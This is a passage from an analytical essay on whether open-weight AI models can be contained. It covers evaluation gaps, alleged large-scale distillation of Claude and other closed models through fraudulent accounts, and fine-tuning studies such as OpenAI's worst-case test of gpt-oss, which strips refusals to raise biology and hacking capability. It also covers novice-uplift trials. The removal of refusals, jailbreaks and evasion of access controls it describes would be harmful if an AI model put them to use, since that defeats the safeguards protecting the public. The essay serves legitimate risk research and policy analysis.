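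A common reply to the July argument is that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out what open models can do. AISI made no special effort to tune its tests to open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, although someone with the weights can remove it. The Japanese institute's first result for GLM-5.3 was a score of 0.61, which would have misleadingly made the model look almost harmless.

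But better settings would probably not have narrowed the closed models' lead in July much. The corrections that raised GLM-5.3's score almost fourteenfold raised GLM-5.2's only from 2.80 to 3.37, and GLM-5.2 still achieved no code execution. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores on other tests to check that it was running GLM-5.2 properly.

Further training made a much bigger difference. GLM-5.3 scored about two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 under the same corrected settings, although the two share a base model and Z.ai announced them only two months apart. Even a careful evaluation of GLM-5.2 in June would have measured only what the model could do at the time and missed how close it was to becoming much more dangerous.

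## Training open models on closed models' outputs

The fourth premise of the containment argument is that selling access to a closed model doesn't give customers its capability. This premise is false if distillation, in which a customer trains another model on the closed model's answers, transfers enough of that capability. In 2026, American companies and officials accused several Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. The accusations are mostly credible, but it is much less clear how far distillation shortens open models' lag behind closed ones, or how well it transfers hazardous skills.

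### Probabilities and text

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher", a method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out in 2015. Suppose the teacher has to continue "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" 60%, "rug" 30% and "floor" 10%. Training adjusts the student to minimise the sum, over all tokens, of

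*−(teacher's probability) × log(student's probability)*

The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The student learns from this one example that "rug" is half as likely as "mat".

A customer who buys text sees only the token the teacher picked, perhaps "mat". Training on that text makes "mat" more likely, but the student learns nothing about alternatives such as "rug" unless the teacher answers many times. Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed developers' interfaces don't provide the information that the original distillation method needs. Most of what people now call distillation is training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote.

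Developers also use closed models for work other than generating text to imitate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies that used its Claude models to write practice tasks for their own models, and one that had Claude grade answers. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly harmless work of this sort, such as cleaning up data a developer already has.

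### Measuring how much transfers

A student's score after training shows little by itself, because the student may have been good already. A better measure is the share of the gap recovered:

*(student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)*

If a student model improves from 20 to 44 and its teacher scores 80, the student has recovered 24 of the 60 points that initially separated them, or 40%. The share exceeds 100% if the student overtakes the teacher. The share alone doesn't determine whether the student has passed a hazard threshold. If the threshold is 60, the student that reaches 44 is below it, but a student that starts at 50 and recovers the same 40% reaches 62.

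DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model in early 2025 are old but unusually clear, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and published the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, reports that DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models of various sizes on 800,000 samples from R1. Epoch AI lists the Qwen models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science, and MATH, a set of competition math problems.

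| Model | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 71.5% | 97.3% |
| 32 billion parameters | 62.1% | 94.3% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| 7 billion | 49.1% | 92.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 33.8% | 83.9% |

These figures don't include the students' earlier scores, but GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. If the smallest student started there, it closed 8.8 points of a 46.5-point gap, or 19%, and the share was smaller if it started higher. The same calculation gives at most 80% for the largest student in the table.

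Even the smallest student did well on MATH, probably because MATH mostly tests methods of reasoning, while GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch analysis, would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. This limits what distillation can put on a home computer, but it limits a student as large as Kimi K3 much less.

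### What American companies alleged

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's outputs to train competing models without permission. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba, telling two senators that people affiliated with the company had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a report on Euronext.

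| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, images |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers |

Anthropic competes with these companies, and its February announcement also argued for export controls on chips, so it had reasons to make the problem look large. But its evidence was fairly specific. It matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Within 24 hours of the release of a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. The same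 month, OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models (Defense One, 2026).

Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together got 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks that much text could meaningfully improve a model. By comparison, a dataset used in the later training of Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had about 20 billion tokens. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

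Lambert may be too quick to dismiss DeepSeek's requests. At his own rate of tokens per request, they come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion. DeepSeek's requests for grades were probably shorter than the coding sessions Lambert had in mind, and a large model may need more data than the small models distilled from R1 did. Still, a few billion well-chosen tokens can teach a model a good deal about one skill.

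### What governments alleged and how China replied

On 23 April the White House sent government departments a memorandum about "industrial-scale" distillation, mainly by organisations in China. It named no companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that distillation let foreign developers sell models that looked comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost. According to ASIS International, he also wrote that it let them strip out security protocols. *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University, notes that the memorandum accepted legitimate distillation as an essential part of AI development.

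On 8 September, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training on closed models' outputs, and listed the models each had allegedly targeted. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports their claim that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens of output from the closed models Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The agencies called this practice, known as distillation, the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data it had allegedly obtained this way.

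In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the report, which describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

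These papers confirm that the practice was ordinary work in China, since the researchers had no reason to exaggerate it. But the examples are too small to confirm that companies used tens of millions of exchanges to build their flagship models.

China's government denied that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. In July, a spokesperson said in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the charge lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. In private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

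The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This argument is partly convincing for K3, which Kratsios accused Moonshot of training on answers from Claude Fable, according to The Decoder. When Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been on sale for fewer than twenty days because of the government's order. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but most of K3's ability must have come from elsewhere, possibly including older Claude models.

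The claim that Americans do the same is partly right. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, were trained on text generated by OpenAI's models. Fudan University's article also cites Composer 2, a coding model that the American company behind the editor Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That is a different practice, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on. Neither example makes much difference to containment, because a hazardous skill in an open model is equally available whether or not the developer acquired it lawfully.

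### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Ho tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. Judging by the models distilled from R1, it reduced the computing needed for a given GPQA score severalfold, and for a given MATH score a hundredfold or more. He distrusts estimates that vary so much between tests, so he looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters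 than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56% of the time.

From this patchy evidence, Ho weakly guesses that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. If the leaders' effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as assumed earlier, a twofold saving is worth about 3.6 months, a threefold saving 5.7 months and a fivefold saving 8.4 months. Open models lag by six or seven months, so if Ho is right, they might be roughly twice as far behind without distillation.

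Lambert doubts that training on closed models' outputs is crucial. His main reason is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The student model has to make these attempts itself, rather than rely on another model's answers, and making them uses most of the computing. He adds that copying a teacher model is harder than it sounds, since researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers makes a student worse.

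DeepSeek's own work partly supports him. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without worked examples, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition. An early version of OpenAI's o1 scored about the same. A developer with a decent base model can therefore start reinforcement learning without a teacher model.

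But DeepSeek also found that, on small models, distillation worked better than applying the same reinforcement learning directly. The two methods also complement each other. A student model that solves a hard task once in 10,000 attempts needs, on average, 10,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. If training on a few thousand purchased solutions raises its success rate to one in 100, it needs only 100. A closed model can also write the tasks and mark the attempts, as Claude allegedly did for DeepSeek. Lambert is right that students must practise for themselves, but purchased answers can make that practice much more efficient.

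### Students that overtake their teachers

The White House memorandum claimed that distilled models don't reproduce the full performance of the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes this with a test of ten hacking scenarios based on unpublished flaws that Lebovic's team had found. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, allegedly a distillation of Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 but worse than two newer closed models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

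Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a closed model can lose points on such a test by declining to attack. AISI's July results are also less favourable to Z.ai, since even the later GLM-5.2 didn't beat Opus 4.6. But a distilled model can certainly outperform the model it learned from. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which for a time was better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

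A student model can match or surpass its teacher in several ways. If the teacher solves a problem in six attempts out of ten and the developer can check the answers, the student can train on only the correct six. It can learn from several teachers with different strengths. It can also keep practising after it has learned what it can from the teacher. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) uses an economic model which assumes that a student can never match its teacher's quality, but that assumption applies only to a student that learns from distillation alone.

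If GLM-5.1 really was better than Opus 4.6 at hacking, that is evidence that distillation doesn't fully explain its ability. Z.ai would also have had to add something that Claude's answers didn't contain, or combine those answers with other sources.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would come from training the same base model twice with equal computing power, once with answers bought from a closed model and once without, and testing both versions on private questions. If distillation is the core of a company's strategy, the version trained without it should be much worse even after full reinforcement learning, but if Lambert is right, reinforcement learning should remove most of the difference. Companies such as Moonshot could run this experiment but have little reason to publish the results.

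A loss of access would be a natural version of the same experiment, because a developer that depends on Claude should fall behind once Anthropic shuts it out. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max more than five months after the end of the campaign that Anthropic described, and Alibaba's own charts showed it competing with Claude at coding. This seems to be only weak evidence against dependence, since Alibaba could have kept the earlier answers, opened new accounts or learned from other companies' models. A clean test would need a developer that had lost access to every strong teacher model.

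The timing of past progress fits poorly with distillation as the main reason Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, uses Epoch's index to estimate the score gap between the two countries' best models. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. The security agencies date the organised distillation campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before them. Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and without distillation the gap might have grown even more in 2025. SCSP also cautions that test scores can't separate distillation from progress Chinese engineers made on their own.

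Comparing open and closed models skill by skill would also help show how much distillation matters. If it matters a great deal, open models should be closest to closed ones in the skills that closed developers sell without restriction, and furthest behind in the skills that their filters block. Kimi K3's weak exploit development fitted that pattern in July, but GLM-5.3 did not fit it a few weeks later.

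On present evidence, distillation probably saves open developers some months. Ho's several-fold estimate is the most careful, though it rests on a few awkward comparisons. Even if American officials are right that distillation is the main reason open models keep up, stopping it would lengthen the lag without making it permanent, because open developers would still have their base models, their own research and reinforcement learning.

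### Whether hazardous skills transfer

A closed developer can sell coding help to everyone and refuse to write attacks, but customers may still be able to use the answers they get to train open models in harmful skills. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that in hazardous chemistry, open models trained on a safeguarded closed model's answers recovered about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model. Refusing dangerous requests is therefore not enough to make the fourth premise true.

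Hacking is even harder to separate from ordinary work because the two share many of the same skills. The campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding, tool use and long tasks. A model needs all three to move through a network or turn a flaw into an exploit, but no filter would block them because honest programmers need them too. Once a developer's model has these skills, the developer can have it practise attacks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

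It is unclear how much of this ability GLM-5.3 gained from American models. Z.ai attributes the gains to further training, but that training could have included purchased answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, allegedly extracted shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared. Filters on both closed models limit what the public can learn from them about attacks, so the most advanced skills probably came from practice.

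Open developers may depend more on closed models' outputs for chemistry and biology than for hacking. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to laboratory work because a program can't check the results within seconds, as it can with an exploit. Blocking distillation might therefore delay chemistry and biology skills more than hacking. This is an inference from how the training works, and nobody has measured it.

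Anthropic and the White House both warn that distilled models lose the original model's safeguards. This loss matters when a company serves a distilled model from its own machines without adding new safeguards, but it matters less when the weights are open, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusal training anyway.

### The seller's dilemma

Anyone who buys access to a closed model also gets outputs that can be used to train other models. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Distillation Game* that the qualities that make an answer useful to a customer, such as clear reasoning and corrected mistakes, also make it useful for training a student model. A developer therefore can't make answers less useful for training without also making them less useful to customers.

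In Sen and colleagues' model, the seller's income is what ordinary users pay plus what the distiller pays for its training data. Using the values from one of their illustrations, scaled to 100 potential customers, the strong model is worth between $0 and $100 to each customer, spread evenly, and is priced at $60, so 40 customers buy it and the seller earns $2,400. A rival then distils a model worth half as much to each customer and charges $15. Ten customers stay with the seller, which now earns $600 from them, while 60 choose the rival, which earns $900. Even if the rival had spent all $900 on the seller's answers, the seller would earn $1,500 in total, $900 less than before.

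If the rival gives its model away, as an open developer does, nobody will pay $60 for the seller's strong model. The seller's best response is to charge $25, which brings in $1,250 from 50 customers. Sen and colleagues suggest that a seller can respond to a rival by distilling its own model and undercutting the rival's price, but it can't undercut a free model.

A higher price for access isn't a dependable defence either. In their model, raising a low price makes the rival buy more answers, and only above a certain level does it buy fewer. Fines work better, because a large enough fine deters the rival completely if the chance of detection rises with the amount it distils. However, a regulator in the model can also force the rival out of the market, and no regulator can recall published weights. A bill that a House committee advanced in April would have the government list the companies responsible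 and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. That might deter a company that wants American customers or investors.

Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Most already hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also takes away one way for honest customers to see where an answer went wrong, but Allouah and colleagues found that student models still learned a nontrivial amount from the summaries that commercial models provide. They also tested defences that alter the answers. These defences made answers slower to produce, and student models that concentrated on the most useful answers learned much more than the usual evaluations had suggested.

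Developers can also screen customers. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had used these routes most often. But some of these customers are the ones developers most want to attract, and resellers can replace banned accounts with new ones. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

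The American security agencies recommended that developers who suspect malicious distillation quietly alter their models' answers to make them less valuable. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an honest customer with worse answers and no way to know. There could be many false alarms. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers. A company that sells to hospitals or banks would find it hard to defend giving altered answers to those 999 customers.

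The surest protection against distillation is to sell the strongest model to very few customers, or to nobody. A vetted hospital or security company is much less likely to resell its access, and a developer can watch a hundred customers more closely than a million. Anthropic's limits on who could use Mythos Preview also kept the model's answers away from distillers. But developers lose the most sales when they restrict the models that were most expensive to train. Lambert thinks no leading developer will risk ending general paid API access soon.

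Withholding a model also achieves little if competitors keep selling similar ones. The security agencies say DeepSeek targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, so a distiller that loses access to one can switch to another of similar ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing warnings loses them few sales, but a company that withholds a model can lose far more to a competitor that sells one in its place, and each company has to decide on its own whether to do so.

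## How much fine-tuning adds to hazardous capability

The fifth premise of the containment argument is that nobody can raise an open model past the hazard threshold after its release. Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing hazardous requests, which takes few resources and works reliably. It can also make the model better at carrying them out, though how much better depends on the domain. In biology, fine-tuning seems mostly to bring out abilities a large language model already has, but in hacking it can add a great deal of skill.

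### Willingness, capability and uplift

People discussing AI and biological weapons often confuse three quantities. Willingness is how often a model answers hazardous requests. Capability is how good its answers are when it tries. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with what was already available, usually a search engine.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 out of 100 hazardous questions but refuses 90 of them. If its refusals are unrelated to whether it can answer correctly, it gives six correct answers. Fine-tuning that removes the refusals raises its score to 60 without adding any knowledge. Further training on biology might raise it to 65. Removing refusals would then account for 54 of the 59 points gained. Uplift is a separate measure of how much the model improves a person's results. If a novice would have found 40 of the answers online but finds 50 with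 the model's help, the uplift is ten answers.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that a model's willingness to answer the same prompts can change from one day to the next. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measures this willingness with 542 prompts written by experts, some harmless and some about the most dangerous topics. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

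SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA-order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. The variants SecureBio tested shared one underlying model, so a refusal rate is poor evidence of what a set of weights can do.

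### Which attacker to plan for

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise developers of earlier open models for reporting mainly how often their models refused unsafe prompts. Such a test covers only the released version, which an attacker can change. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

A developer that publishes weights therefore has to ask what the most capable likely attacker could do with them. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that evaluators should describe this attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. The same weights might be harmless to give a lone amateur but dangerous to give a funded group, so a verdict is hard to interpret if evaluators don't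 say which attacker they assumed.

The most capable attackers may need the model least, because a government weapons programme already has scientists and laboratories. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, agree that such groups may gain less in relative terms, though a small improvement could matter more when they use it. But a skilled team can also publish its improved model for amateurs to use. The attacker to plan for is therefore one who can improve an existing model but couldn't build one as good.

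### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers mostly used reinforcement learning. One round brought refusals close to zero while preserving general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to answer specialist questions and use a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

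They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, also with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology comparison used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of capability.

| Test of fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | About the same as all three |
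| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Average of four SecureBio tests | Similar | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

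The long-answer test shows that a greater willingness to answer can look like greater capability. As released, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it beat the human experts, whose score OpenAI put at about 20%. But it never reached the expert standard at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to ending the model's refusals and giving it a browser. A browser helps by letting the model look things up, and people can connect one to any open model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares an open coding model with similar ones, found the same pattern. Search tools greatly improved answers to questions about specific scientific papers, but every model stayed below the experts on the other biology tasks in that set.

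Fine-tuning hardly helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser was little use either. The fine-tuned model didn't try it 74% of the time, and what it found online helped in only 4% of cases. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles.

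### How far to trust the result

The study's main weakness is that OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools. Suppose gpt-oss rose from 50 to 60 with fine-tuning and a rival scored 57 without it. OpenAI's comparison would put gpt-oss three points ahead, but the rival might reach 67 with the same treatment. The study therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. This bias supports OpenAI's decision to publish, but it also means the study understates how dangerous the existing open models were.

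Wallace and colleagues partly correct for this by comparing the released gpt-oss with the other open models, all without a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the others already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

OpenAI was also judging its own product. In the tests it ran with SecureBio, fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3, a less reassuring result than its internal ones. The study may also have underestimated the model's potential, because the researchers had fairly little training data, used simple tools and did not try adding large amounts of new biological text.

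OpenAI considered the release safe enough partly because o3 was below the "High" level in its safety policy, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The margin was probably thin, because OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The High level is also defined by uplift, but the study measured capability, so it can't show whether a model that answers as well as o3 would help a novice a lot or very little.

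### Open models have since passed o3

The finding that fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below o3 hardly applies to the open models of 2026. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, o3's successor, on Epoch AI's index of general ability. An attacker who starts from Kimi K2.6 therefore has a generally stronger model than o3, which OpenAI used as its upper limit, even before fine-tuning.

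Open models' scientific knowledge has improved as well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on the science test GPQA. CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, about the same as the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On another set of hard science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 79.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both tests are public, which tends to favor open models, and they cover science in general, so they are only a rough guide to capability in hazardous biology.

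Closed models have also improved. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it outscored every expert on its fixed sets of biology questions. If open models trail in biology by six or seven months, as they do in general ability, one would have reached that level in October or November. This is an extrapolation, and the lag could well be longer, because open developers may depend more on closed models' answers in biology than in hacking.

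At these levels of ability, any developer would struggle to show that a model is safe. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that publishes the weights of a similarly capable model has the same doubt and can't restrict the model later.

Wallace and colleagues expected some of this. Like Tse and colleagues, they warned that small increases in risk from one open release to the next could add up. They also thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

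### What GLM-5.2 is willing to answer

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks didn't make it much worse and often made its answers less detailed.

In these tests, CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer could score as well as a right one. The American models had their filters on, as they do for ordinary customers. The comparison therefore shows what users without technical skill will encounter, and for them GLM-5.2 is more permissive.

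The refusal rate barely matters to someone who fine-tunes the weights, which is why CAISI describes its results as a lower bound. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would remove the refusals, add tools and specialist training, and check whether the answers were right.

### Trials with novices

Biology benchmarks gave good reason for alarm in 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But it was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do laboratory work.

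*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

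Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

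So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also got further, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did longer tasks that required programming. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only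 the internet.

AI gave no advantage on one virology task in which every participant received the key scientific paper. The AI group scored 53% and the group without AI scored 58%, which the researchers treat as no difference. Much of the uplift on other tasks may therefore have come from help finding the right source, which is less useful to someone who already knows where to look.

Safeguards were not much of an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Hong and colleagues had the models' safety classifiers switched off from the start. Since open models have caught up with the closed models of mid-2025, the laboratory trial is a fair guide to how much an open model of that standard, used without filters, would help a beginner.

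### Why good answers don't finish experiments

Each answer on a benchmark is scored separately, but a laboratory procedure fails if any step fails. If a beginner can do the hardest manual step only 5% of the time, perfect advice about everything else can't raise the chance of finishing above 5%. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows movements that are hard to describe in text.

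Experts also write the benchmark questions, and they know the technical terms and include the facts that matter. A novice may ask the wrong question and then fail to notice a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices with AI, so the novices were getting much less out of the models than they could have.

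OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI says it made them because existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Many people had taken the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. In one task, participants had to make a choice at a computer before starting the manual work. By the original count, 56 people chose correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work, which puts the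 success rate at the manual stage at 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial could therefore show more uplift, even if beginners are no more skilled with their hands. The 41% may be somewhat too high as a measure of manual skill, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench.

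Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't count on inexperience for protection. But participants in the trial mostly failed, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up the laboratory, but could take longer than eight weeks or recruit someone with training.

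It is therefore unclear whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect, as GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges. GovAI, an AI governance research group, wants new trials every six months and says researchers should start piloting ways to measure uplift to experts. Experts may be the more worrying group because they can ask precise questions, spot mistakes and do the manual work themselves.

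In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 results make an uplift that large unlikely for the models tested, but those models are now well behind the best open ones.

### Where fine-tuning adds new ability

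For large language models in biology, the best evidence still indicates that fine-tuning mainly unlocks capabilities the model already has. With gpt-oss, the gains came largely from removing refusals and adding a browser, and after targeted training the model still performed worse than experts at its weakest skill. This may be partly because reinforcement learning is poorly suited to laboratory work. Training on a closed model's answers could add more, as it did in hazardous chemistry.

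Specialised biological models are different because fine-tuning can give them information they never had. Developers train these smaller models mostly on biological data such as genetic sequences or proteins. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned it on such viruses. The correlation between its predictions of the effects of mutations and laboratory measurements then rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. That is still weak, but it approached the level of a model whose developers had left nothing out.

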